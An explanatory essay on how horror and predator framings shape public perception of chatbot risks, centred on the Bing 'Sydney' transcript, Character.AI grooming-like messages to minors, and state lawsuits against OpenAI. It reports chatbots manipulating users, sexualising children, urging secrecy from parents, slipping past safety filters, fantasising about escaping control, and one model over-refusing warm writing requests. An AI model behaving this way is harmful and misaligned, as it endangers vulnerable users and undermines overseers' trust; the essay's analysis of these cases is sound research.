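# How horror and predator stories about AI shape public views of chatbot risks

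## How a story can change which dangers people notice

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on a large language model, a system that learns statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and produces a likely continuation of the conversation it receives. People use chatbots to search, write and code. About half of American adults use them, and 14% turn to them for companionship or emotional support, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026) by JCOTS, a study commission of the Virginia legislature. Pew found in 2025 that 64% of American teenagers use them.

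A companion chatbot is one that people build or use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, but companion chatbots are not clearly separate from general assistants. JCOTS defines them by their design and marketing, then concludes that the distinction means little for policy because a general assistant can hold the same emotional conversation. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended.

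Most people have probably never seen a chatbot do serious harm. They learn about the danger from films, news reports, lawsuits and campaigns, where two kinds of story recur.

In a horror narrative, AI is a monster, an alien mind or a creation that turns on its makers. The plot is much older than the technology. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) count the rebellious robot among the most common figures in fiction about machines, with examples from the novel *Erewhon* (1872) to *The Matrix* (1999). The machine is the villain, its makers or humanity at large are the victims, and the obvious remedy is to switch the machine off, lock it in or never build it.

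In a predator narrative, a chatbot or the company behind it stalks, seduces or grooms a vulnerable person. (Grooming means gaining a child's trust, secrecy and dependence in order to abuse the child.) Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death, spoke of "a predator or a stranger in your home" in the BBC's *'A predator in your home'*. The victim is a single, named person, usually young. The villain may be a company that a parent can sue, so the remedies are ordinary ones: age limits, safer design, warnings to parents and damages.

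### The Sydney episode

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat mode that ran on OpenAI's technology. On the evening of 14 February Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked with it for two hours. Two days later he described the experience in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), and the newspaper printed the transcript alongside.

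Roose first asked the chatbot about its rules, and it produced cheerful text saying that they were helpful and that it didn't want to change any of them. He then introduced the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide and repress, and asked what the chatbot's was like. Its first answer expressed doubt that a chat mode had one. He asked it to try anyway and to be as unfiltered as possible. After a disclaimer that this was just an experiment, the chatbot generated text about wanting to be free, powerful and alive. When he asked which destructive acts would satisfy such a self, it listed hacking and spreading misinformation, and later making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes. A safety filter erased some of these lists as they appeared. Roose rephrased the request as a hypothetical, and when the chatbot generated a request to change the subject, he urged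 it "as a friend" to keep going.

The chatbot had begun to end its replies by asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it, and he typed that he trusted and liked it. About an hour into the conversation, it offered to tell him a secret, and he asked to hear it. It said that it was really Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chat mode, and that it was in love with him. For much of the second hour, it kept returning to this declaration while he tried to discuss films and programming languages, and it insisted that his marriage was unhappy. When he finally asked for help buying a rake, it gave him a page of sensible shopping advice and ended with another plea for love.

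Roose described his conversation with Bing as a meeting with a hidden person. He described the chatbot as having two personas, a helpful "Search Bing" and a "moody, manic-depressive teenager" trapped inside a search engine. He remarked that in a film, an engineer would now run to pull the plug, and he ended with a foreboding that AI had crossed a threshold. His account has nearly all the elements of the horror narrative, with a captive creature that resents its makers and dreams of escape. The second hour, in which he saw the chatbot turn from a flirt into an "obsessive stalker", is closer to the predator narrative, although the person pursued was an adult journalist testing a product.

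Roose also acknowledged the limits of his evidence. He wrote that he had pushed the system out of its comfort zone, that it could not carry out any of the acts it described, that it was not sentient, and that it might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. But his account made the chatbot's declaration of love seem more sudden than it was. He wrote that it came "out of nowhere", but in the transcript it comes in the third reply after he told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it, and just after he asked for its secret.

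A reporter could have written up the same transcript as a software fault, and Microsoft had already published most of the material for such a story. About a week after the launch, the company wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that Bing could become repetitive or give answers outside its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It explained that long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes mirrors the user's tone. TechRadar took this approach in *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. A similar story about Roose's evening might open, "Microsoft's experimental search assistant generates hostile and romantic text when conversations run long, and the company may limit their length." Microsoft soon capped conversations at five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Its next *The new Bing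 & Edge* post reported that only about 1% of conversations had reached 50 messages.

In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, a post on the AI Incident Database blog, McGregor (2023) analyzed the transcript and compared the chatbot to an improvising comedian, who must accept whatever a partner proposes and build on it. Before each conversation, Microsoft gave the model hidden instructions, including to be positive, entertaining and engaging. Roose's question about a dark inner self introduced a premise that conflicted with those instructions, and every follow-up question made that premise a larger part of the text the model was continuing. Even the chatbot's pleas to be left alone may have been a continuation of earlier text. If Microsoft's filter placed its refusals in the conversation history, which McGregor presumed but could not confirm, the model would have carried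 on in the character of someone who had just refused. And because people have written so much fiction about machines that rebel, a program that continues text in a likely way will tend to reproduce that plot once a user has set the scene.

Roine and colleagues, who study narrative, reach a similar conclusion. In their reading, the rebellion plot followed Roose's suggestion that the chatbot's creators feared it would grow too powerful and betray them, and the love plot followed his professions of trust and affection. They add that the request for a rake finally broke the spell. That is slightly too neat, because the chatbot went back to declaring its love before the evening ended.

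On the cause of the behaviour, the fault version seems to me the better supported of the two.

The fault version still doesn't fully explain the chatbot's behavior. Roose told the chatbot that he was married and asked more than once to change the subject, but the declarations continued, so his prompts explain how the theme began better than why it continued. The fault version also suited Microsoft, since it draws attention to unusual users and away from the decision to release the product. It also omits the effect on users. Roose understood how language models work and still had trouble sleeping. The same chatbot compared O'Brien, another technology reporter, to Hitler and Stalin, and in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* he described himself as unsettled despite knowing that it could neither think nor feel. Roose came away worried that such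 systems would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, a worry that does not depend on the machine having any desires.

### Agenda setting, framing and availability

Coverage of this kind can act on readers in at least three ways.

Agenda setting is the effect of news coverage on what people think about. When editors give a subject space and prominence, readers take this as a sign that it is important and later name it when asked what matters. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the classic test of this idea during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most and compared the answers with the news. The priorities matched closely, but this alone does not show that the coverage shaped voters' concerns, since editors also follow their readers' concerns.

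After the Bing chatbot launched, its confessions in two-hour conversations got more attention than its factual errors, which probably affected far more users. In the same post that discussed long conversations, Microsoft reported trouble with live sports scores and said it planned to give the model four times as much source data for questions such as those about figures in financial reports. Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) appeared on the day of Roose's column, and a year later Roose, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, recalled wall-to-wall coverage and mentions in congressional hearings. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, treated Bing's oddities as factual errors one day and wrote the next that the whole focus on facts was "missing the point".

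Framing concerns which cause and which remedy people see once they are looking. To frame, in the definition that Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* takes from Entman (1993), in *Framing*, is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more prominent, so as to promote a certain definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. The steps are easiest to follow when the facts stay fixed. Here is Roose's transcript under three frames:

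| | Horror | Predator | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A machine wants to escape control | A chatbot pursues a man who has asked to change the subject | A search tool generates unsuitable text |
| Cause | Its hidden desires | A product that fosters attachment | Long sessions and emotional prompts |
| Judgment | Its makers were reckless | The company exploits its users | Testing turned up a defect |
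| Remedy | Shut it down or confine it | Protect vulnerable users, hold the company liable | Cap the session, adjust the tone |

Readers who accept the first column have little reason to ask for age checks, and those who accept the third may see no need for a law. People who build AI face the same choice of frames. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found one lasting dispute over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind, and they list assigning responsibility among the problems that people use frames to solve. Their study describes the frames in circulation but does not measure how much any of them influences the public.

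The availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s, is the tendency to judge an event as common when examples come easily to mind. Vivid examples come to mind easily. Suppose a parent has read several of the headlines that JCOTS collects about teenagers who died after long exchanges with chatbots, and must now guess how often teenagers' conversations go that way. The parent remembers the headlines but has no memory of the millions of conversations about homework, and so may guess too high. JCOTS also cites a New York Times count of more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use within a year. That count includes only cases reporters found, so it doesn't show how common such crises are, and the true number could be higher.

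The parent's guess is not necessarily too high. Harm that happens in private may go unreported, and Knox and colleagues regard the extreme cases as only the most visible part of a wider range of harms. The heuristic explains why a guess might follow the news, but we would need data about use to tell whether the guess is wrong, and in which direction.

### Four outcomes that can move separately

Writers often say that a story "raised fears" or "changed opinion", which can mean a change in any of four things. Awareness is whether people have heard of a harm. Concern is how much it worries them. Salience is how prominent it is in their minds compared with other issues. Policy support is the share of people who favour a given rule when asked.

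In an invented example, a thousand people answer the same questions before and after a month of reports about a lawsuit over a companion chatbot. The number who have heard that such products can harm teenagers rises from 300 to 800, and the number who are very worried doubles from 200 to 400. But only ten people name AI as the most important problem facing the country, both before and after, because they still have rent and medical bills to worry about. Support for mandatory age checks rises only from 780 to 790. Most people already liked the idea, including many who had never thought about chatbots, so support had little room to grow. A newspaper report that worry had doubled would be accurate, and so would a lobbyist's claim to a legislator that hardly any voter had changed priorities.

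Support for age checks may also rise among people who are no more worried than before, for example if a trusted politician endorses the checks.

Real polls can be misread in the same way. JCOTS cites a finding that 40% of American adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and an Ipsos survey in which 60% favour government regulation to keep AI outputs from causing harm. The 40% figure measures something like concern, and the 60% figure measures policy support. A legislator can't tell from either figure how many people would base their vote on the issue, or whether a news story produced the opinion.

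### What each kind of study can establish

In a content analysis, researchers sample articles, films or posts and record which harms and culprits appear in them and how prominently. The method can show that newspapers in different countries stress different AI risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines this kind of variation across nations and political leanings. With a separate estimate of how often each harm occurs, content analysis can also show which harms the news over-reports. It cannot show whether anyone read the articles or believed them.

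An opinion poll, ideally of a representative sample, measures how many people hold a view at a given time. Repeating the poll with the same wording shows whether that share has changed, but it is harder to tell why. If people who saw a film about a murderous AI are more worried than people who did not, the film may have worried them, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to see it. A change after February 2023 could likewise reflect the Sydney coverage, the spread of ChatGPT at work, or both.

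A randomized survey experiment can address that problem. Researchers could randomly assign half of their participants to read Roose's column and the other half to read a report that treats the same transcript as a software fault, then ask everyone about all four outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance can be attributed to the text. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports a similar study, in which participants answered questions before and after reading passages that described AI in more or less humanlike terms. The questions covered loss of human control, the replacement of human work, responsibility for harm, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The passages had modest immediate effects on participants' answers.

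That result counts against the idea that occasional humanlike verbs transform opinion. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the Sydney story, because participants read a passage once, on request, and answer straight away, whereas a famous story reaches people repeatedly over months, through friends, comedians and newspapers. Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause, but usually only for small amounts of exposure and over short periods. A famous story can also reach other chatbots. *AI Gossip* (2025) recounts how chatbots with no connection to Bing later produced hostile text about Roose, including a rant that ended in a declaration of hatred.

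### The views in dispute

Some parents and researchers say "predator" fairly describes what certain chatbots do. They argue that text that flatters a child, invites secrets and criticises the parents works as grooming, whether or not anything behind the text intends harm. Sceptics see a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the harm, and point to the great majority of users who are not harmed.

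Other critics object mainly to the horror narrative, for two different reasons. One is that stories of AI catastrophe draw concern away from harms happening now. The other is that film-like images lead people to dismiss serious risks as fiction. The first objection assumes that people take the stories seriously and the second assumes that they don't, so they could both be true of different audiences. Frightening fiction may also be useful. Knox and colleagues searched science fiction for harmful traits of AI companions, on the grounds that it can reveal risks long before researchers observe or discuss them.

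Much of the disagreement is about facts. The charge of panic is stronger if serious harm is rare among users but dominates the news. If harm is widespread and mostly hidden, the parents' alarm looks more like an early warning. Earlier scares about media and technology offer some evidence of how often such alarms prove right. The distraction claim needs evidence that concern about one AI harm lowers concern about another, since people may worry about both. The discredit claim needs evidence that cinematic images make real risks less believable. Crediting or blaming frightening stories for new regulation requires evidence that they raise support for it, not only awareness or concern. By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS, so researchers can check whether legislators wrote rules for the most common harms or for the ones that made the news.

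## The case that "predator" describes what some chatbots do

Parents and child-safety groups who call certain chatbots predators know that no person is typing the messages. Their claim concerns what the messages do to a child, and it has four premises that can stand or fall separately:

- Grooming is a pattern of conduct, which an observer can recognize without knowing anyone's motive.
- Some chatbots have produced that pattern in conversations with children.
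- The child suffers harm whether or not anyone intended it.
- The company that runs the chatbot gains from the child's attachment.

### Recognizing grooming from the messages

In September 2024 an American mother searched her 11-year-old daughter's phone and found dozens of conversations on Character.AI, where users exchange messages with AI-generated characters. *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn't know why*, a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that a character named "Mafia Husband" had sent the girl sexual messages and threats. The mother, identified only as H, thought an adult was sending them and called the police. A cybercrime detective told her that a program had generated the text. H recalled that the police wanted to act but couldn't, "because there's not a real person on the other end."

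H's mistake is good evidence that people can identify grooming by conduct. She knew almost nothing about Character.AI, so she based her conclusion on the text alone. A child reading the same messages can't see a motive behind them either. A British mother described a slower case to the BBC. Her autistic 13-year-old son turned to Character.AI for friendship because other children were bullying him at school. Over about eight months, the chatbot's messages moved from sympathy and thanks for his trust to declarations of love and complaints about his parents' rules, and then to sexual text and encouragement to run away. She said the chatbot "perfectly mimicked the predatory behaviour of a human groomer." Character.AI told the BBC that it couldn't comment on the case.

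One objection to the word "predator" is that grooming aims at abuse, and a language model has no such plan. It continues the scene it has, like the improvising comedian in McGregor's comparison. The British mother accepts this when she uses the word "mimicked". She claims that the imitation was close enough to affect her son as real grooming would. Others who hold her view add that the sexual conversation is itself the abuse, even if it never leads to a meeting or a photograph. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan, argues that people should take sexual grooming by AI as seriously as other sexual exploitation online.

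The argument for calling a chatbot a predator is strong when the conversation turns sexual, but weaker for the best-known case against ChatGPT. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with it, and his family sued OpenAI. In *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, Burtell and Thayer (2026) present the case as an example of alienation from parents and report that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts. Secrecy and dependence are both parts of grooming, but in their account nobody sought the boy's trust in order to abuse him. Calling this grooming would stretch the word to cover any chatbot that becomes a child's only confidant. "Isolation" is a more exact name for the serious harm the family alleges.

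### Fifty hours on children's accounts

Distressing messages to a few families can't show whether a platform produces such text regularly. ParentsTogether Action, a parents' advocacy group, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online, tried to find out. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (ParentsTogether Action, 2025) describes how adult testers invented five children aged 12 to 15, gave each one interests and troubles, and opened Character.AI accounts in their names. The testers registered four of the children at their stated ages. Character.AI didn't accept users under 13, so they registered the fifth, a 12-year-old, as 13 but told each character she was 12.

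The testers picked ten characters per child that had at least 5,000 previous interactions and were likely to appeal to a child with those interests. They talked with each character for 15 minutes and established the child's age within the first five. They then dropped the characters that gave only perfunctory or repetitive replies and held conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the remaining 26.

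In about 50 hours, the testers logged 669 incidents, counting each reply with harmful content as one incident regardless of its length. They classed 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation and addiction, 98 as violence or self-harm, 58 as mental health risks, and 44 as racism and hate speech.

Some of the conversations closely follow the pattern of grooming. A character presented as a 34-year-old art teacher offered the 12-year-old a private lesson, swore her to secrecy and confessed romantic feelings for her. Another character urged the same child to move to a "private chat" after the platform's filter blocked one of its messages. The testers compare this to predators drawing children from monitored sites to unmonitored ones, although this conversation was already private and a move would have achieved nothing. The character seems to have repeated a familiar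 grooming line, which fits the view that a chatbot can imitate grooming without pursuing anything. The imitation is still concerning because a 12-year-old could be exposed to it.

The total of 296 is less informative than these examples. The testers' list of grooming behaviors includes simulated sexual activity and advice to hide a relationship from parents, but also flirting, excessive praise, gifts, cuddling and picking someone up. The total doesn't show how many incidents were of the more serious kind. The groups don't report checking whether two people would code the same reply the same way. They also have an interest in the result, since they want Character.AI limited to adults.

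The testers also steered some of the role-play, and they acknowledge raising sensitive topics in some conversations to see how the character would respond. In the published examples, the supposed child sometimes declares love first, jokes about running away or proposes sneaking a phone into school, and the character takes up the idea. Several of the characters, such as "Enticed Stepsister," had a suggestive premise. A skeptic could fairly say that the adult testers led the program to what they were looking for.

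R's conversations are the best evidence against the claim that children start the sexual talk. She opened them with greetings such as "What's up? I'm bored," and when she typed that she didn't want a sexual encounter, the character's reply dismissed her refusal. Elizabeth Malesa, a clinical psychologist in Maryland, told the Post about a 13-year-old patient whose "pretty benign prompts" to a companion app about his identity quickly led to sexual content. He was confused but curious, and kept going. Even when a child starts the flirtation, parents can answer that we would blame an adult who continued it. The testers' accounts listed a minor's age, and the testers repeated it in the chat.

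The steering therefore matters mainly for estimating how often ordinary children meet such text, which requires data on real use. It matters much less for whether Character.AI would produce the text for an account registered to a minor. *AI Companions Decoded*, based on tests by another child-safety group, Common Sense Media, likewise found the platform's guardrails for teenagers easy to get around.

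The predator story also tends to leave out the people who write the characters, and it merges everyone involved into one villain. Any user of Character.AI could create and publish a character, and when the testers did so, theirs went live immediately, without any apparent safety review. So a user probably wrote the premise of "Mafia Husband," the model generated replies from it, and the company offered the result in an app that Apple's App Store then rated suitable for 12-year-olds.

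### Harm without an offender

Megan Garcia's case made the argument famous. Her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, began talking obsessively to a Character.AI character in late spring 2023 and died by suicide within ten months. Afterwards, she found romantic and explicit messages, which she believes encouraged his suicidal thoughts and caused his death. Character.AI denied her allegations and settled in January 2026. In June, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) listed the settlement alongside rulings that had refused chatbot companies the protection of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the conversations caused Sewell's death.

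The other cases have the same gap. R became withdrawn, cried at night and had panic attacks during the months she used Character.AI, and she improved after her parents intervened. But she had also downloaded TikTok and Snapchat, which H blamed at first, and she was getting therapy and a lot of attention from adults as she improved. In a Texas suit that Burtell and Thayer describe, a mother alleges that her autistic son, J.F., had never harmed himself before he used Character.AI and began within weeks. Troubled children may also be more likely to seek out a companion, as the bullied British boy did. Any of these families may be right about the cause, but a single child's history can't establish it.

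Parents can reply that their argument doesn't depend on proving a later illness. If an adult sent an 11-year-old sexual threats, nobody would wait for a diagnosis before calling it harmful. That seems right for the sexual conversations. For suicide and self-harm, the question of whether the chatbot caused the harm remains. Burtell and Thayer report that defenders of the current rules say some children among millions of users will inevitably discuss suicide and act on it, and that a child could find much the same material through a search engine or in a library.

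They answer that the chatbots took an active part, and their most telling detail concerns OpenAI's own safety system. It flagged more than 300 of Adam Raine's messages as self-harm content, and the rate rose from about two a week in December 2024 to 20 a week by April 2025. According to the family's complaint, the system never stopped a conversation and no warning reached his parents. A library has no comparable record of a reader's decline. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could detect the danger but had not connected its detection system to anything that would protect him. That charge is damning, but it describes a badly designed product rather than a predator.

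Child exploitation laws also depend on having someone to charge. Kevin Roughton, who commands North Carolina's task force on internet crimes against children, told the Post that such laws assume "an identifiable human offender," and that investigators have very limited options when an AI system acts without direct human control. H saw the messages as a crime and went to the police, who could do nothing. That left a civil claim against the company, which her lawyers said they intended to file.

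### What the companies gain

Critics of the word "predator" also complain that it draws attention to a menacing character and away from the people who decide what the product may do. The best evidence for their complaint comes from Meta, whose internal chatbot guidelines described it as "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Burtell and Thayer report that Meta removed this language only after journalists asked about it. Employees wrote this rule, so it can't be explained as something a model made up, as a strange reply in a long role-play might be.

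Burtell and Thayer go further and accuse Meta of "steering its models toward behavior that is predatory for children." They point to court filings from January 2026, which allege that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally rejected guardrails for minors that his staff had recommended. The guideline by itself shows that Meta was prepared to tolerate romantic conversations with children, but not that anyone pushed the models toward them.

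There is better evidence that companies wanted users to keep coming back. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation that argues for a legal duty of care, cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention." H discovered Character.AI through emails in her daughter's inbox, one with the subject line "Jump back in." When the testers took breaks, many characters sent messages prompting them to return. All the adult testers reported some compulsion to continue longer than they had intended.

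Users' attachment does not necessarily make a chatbot company profitable. Character.AI had devoted teenage users, but it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, which it attributed to high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive also cited "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Its founders did better than the company, since Google had rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. The fourth premise should therefore say only that companies have sought growth through attachment and that some people have gained from that growth.

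The premise is also harder to apply to general assistants. OpenAI says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. If so, romance and companionship are a small part of what it offers them. These are the company's own figures, though, and Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media doubts that OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

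Parents who speak of predators have a fair answer to the charge that they excuse the companies. Garcia sued one, and ParentsTogether Action asks Character.AI to verify ages, audit its safety and stop sending minors messages that prompt them to return. But the word also encourages parents to blame themselves. The British mother spoke of her family's "crushing guilt of not recognising the predator," and H said that she, too, blamed herself. A story about a stranger in the house implies that the parents failed to keep him out, though these parents had checked devices and deleted forbidden apps. It was Character.AI's management that began, in November 2025, to remove the ability of users under 18 to chat with its characters.

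### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately in their own state courts, but they share outside lawyers, and the complaints contain long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. A secondary charge is that the company collected children's data without proper consent. The attorneys general want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

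Parts of the complaints resemble the predator narrative. The states present ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways to manipulate users and make them dependent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents, authorities or friends. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the states contend that chatbots are "preying on the vulnerable," but that phrase is the reporter's paraphrase.

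The legal claims use terms other than "predator". KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska is suing under its consumer protection, deceptive trade practices and age-appropriate design laws. Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, describing children as "lab rats" in a race for users. In that metaphor, the focus is on the company, and its offense is recklessness rather than seduction.

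Florida, which in June became the first state to sue OpenAI, used similar language in its complaint. The Florida Attorney General (2026) describes minors as addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion to collect their data." The phrase would suit a story about a predator, but the state's legal claims are for deceptive and unfair trade practices, public nuisance, negligence and strict liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a dangerous defect even if it was careful. The state cites Adam Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

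States have practical reasons for this choice of words. A state that alleges deception has to show what the company told people and why it was misleading. It doesn't have to show that a program meant to harm a child, so it avoids the objection about intent that applies to the comparison with grooming. States also have experience with such claims from tobacco, opioid and social media cases. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' social media addiction, which resolved claims by nearly every state. The law firm that represents Kentucky in an earlier chatbot suit played a leading role in the opioid and social media cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

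The sexual conversations in this section came from Character.AI, and Meta had the rule that allowed romantic ones. The states' lawsuits, however, concern ChatGPT. Their main complaints are about encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, delusions and flattery. A parent who has read about "Mafia Husband" and then hears that eight states have sued a chatbot company could easily assume the suits are about grooming.

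The states also borrow from the horror narrative. They accuse OpenAI of creating rogue AI agents that hacked other companies and deceived their users, and Iowa makes OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count. Idaho writes of "a plausible threat of civilisational collapse." The same set of lawsuits therefore blames one company for both a chatbot that manipulates teenagers and machines that escape control.

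OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them. It also says that no system is perfect (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversations, and the Associated Press notes that all the states' allegations may date from before then. The states answer that the new version may be no safer. Common Sense Media tested it in October and found that it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product.

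## The case that the alarm is a moral panic

Some free-speech lawyers, technology writers and users of companion chatbots see the lawsuits and bills as a moral panic. People often use that phrase to dismiss worries they don't share, but it comes from a sociological theory whose specific claims we can check against the alarm over chatbots.

### Folk devils and five criteria

In 1964, groups of young people known as Mods and Rockers skirmished in English seaside towns. A newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history," and rumors spread that troops were on their way. Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) is about this reaction more than the fights. In Cohen's account, a panic starts when a group or condition starts to look like a threat to society's values. Newspapers present it as a stereotype, editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and experts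 offer diagnoses and cures. Then the panic fades or gets worse. The group at the center becomes a folk devil, a visible reminder of what respectable people should not be.

Thirty years later, Cohen added that a successful panic needs a suitable enemy, preferably a soft target with little power, and a suitable victim the public can identify with. People must also believe that the trouble is part of something wider. He stressed that the label means people have exaggerated the problem, either in itself or compared with more serious ones, not that nothing happened.

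The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in 1994. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out their five criteria:

- **Concern:** people worry more than before about the behavior of some group, as polls, news coverage and lobbying can show.
- **Hostility:** they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** society, or a large segment of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
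- **Disproportion:** public concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
- **Volatility:** the panic erupts suddenly and subsides quickly.

The concept of a moral panic depends on alarm being out of proportion to the threat. In *Moral Panics*, Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) accept that a genuine threat can still set off a panic. For example, they call methamphetamine harmful but question news reports that trying it once brings "instant addiction."

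### What the critics say

Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* makes the critics' case most fully. Published while Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI was still in court, it notes that parents had already sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne, the heavy metal band Judas Priest, a game company and Netflix over suicides, generally without success. It argues that the public story, in which a chatbot talked a boy into suicide, went beyond the evidence. Research on chatbots and young people's mental health was thin, and in the published messages the chatbot seemed to the writer to oppose suicide when the subject came up openly. The writer suspected that the romantic messages were included in the case mainly to disgust jurors.

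The article also concedes that chatbots may harm some young people, and that Character.AI's product failed to warn anyone that Garcia's son was in danger. Its best proposal is for both sides to agree in advance on what evidence would show harm. Researchers would then run studies with decent sample sizes and clinically validated measures, and look for effects large enough to matter.

That would be a fair test, but the writer doesn't apply the same caution to social media. He or she flatly denies that social media worsens young people's mental health, although the US Surgeon General publicly warned of that danger in 2023. The writer also gives too little weight to the sexual messages, which parents can condemn whatever caused the death.

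Jess Miers, a professor who studies AI and suicide, wrote Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* in response to an episode of *Last Week Tonight* in which the comedian John Oliver blamed chatbot companies for several suicides. She says the people in the current lawsuits showed warning signs before they ever used a chatbot, and that reporters who focus on the conversations rarely ask why others missed those signs. She also objects to the phrase "AI psychosis," which she considers a media invention that makes users look ill. One person she quotes complained that Oliver made users of Nomi, a companion app, "look like kooks." A Nomi user described becoming more open with friends and family.

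Miers thinks that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or call the police. Her point matters for suicide prevention, since many suicidal people tell no one. But her evidence comes mostly from people who volunteered their stories, and people harmed by a chatbot may be less likely to come forward.

Writers on both sides cite the same survey of about 1,000 Replika users. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* cites the 30 who said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. In *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, Mandy McLean, an AI developer who worries about companion chatbots, cites a participant who felt dependent on Replika. She adds that 8% of the users, and 13% of those in crisis, said it displaced their relationships with people. These are all users' own reports, and they don't show what would have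 happened without the chatbot.

The civil-liberties argument is about adults. FIRE, a free-speech group, warns that if the lawsuits succeed, companies will have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users, and every adult will be "treated as if they are on suicide watch."

### The wrong remedy for a real danger

Critics can accept that the danger is real and still object to how people respond to it. In *The Satanic Panic Found a Chat Window*, a 57-year-old author who works with several chatbot characters, and who drafted the essay with help from one of them, writes that panic "usually finds the wrong handle and yanks until something breaks." She remembers when adults blamed heavy metal and Dungeons & Dragons for teenagers' deaths, but she says the comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a record, can answer a lonely person and adapt to loneliness, grief or desire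 as the conversation goes on.

She complains that the public treats the model, the character, the memory system, the age checks, the business model and the user's own distress as one thing called "AI". In her view, companies respond by making chatbots colder, which protects nobody. She is dyslexic and has ADHD, and she says one of Anthropic's models treated her requests for vivid, warm language as an attempt to manipulate it. She would rather have age limits, proper crisis procedures and products that users can easily leave. ParentsTogether Action would support much of that list, so the disagreement is over what adults may do. Her evidence that alarm caused the colder tone is weak. She cites Anthropic's own description of a more neutral model, which shows that the tone changed but not why.

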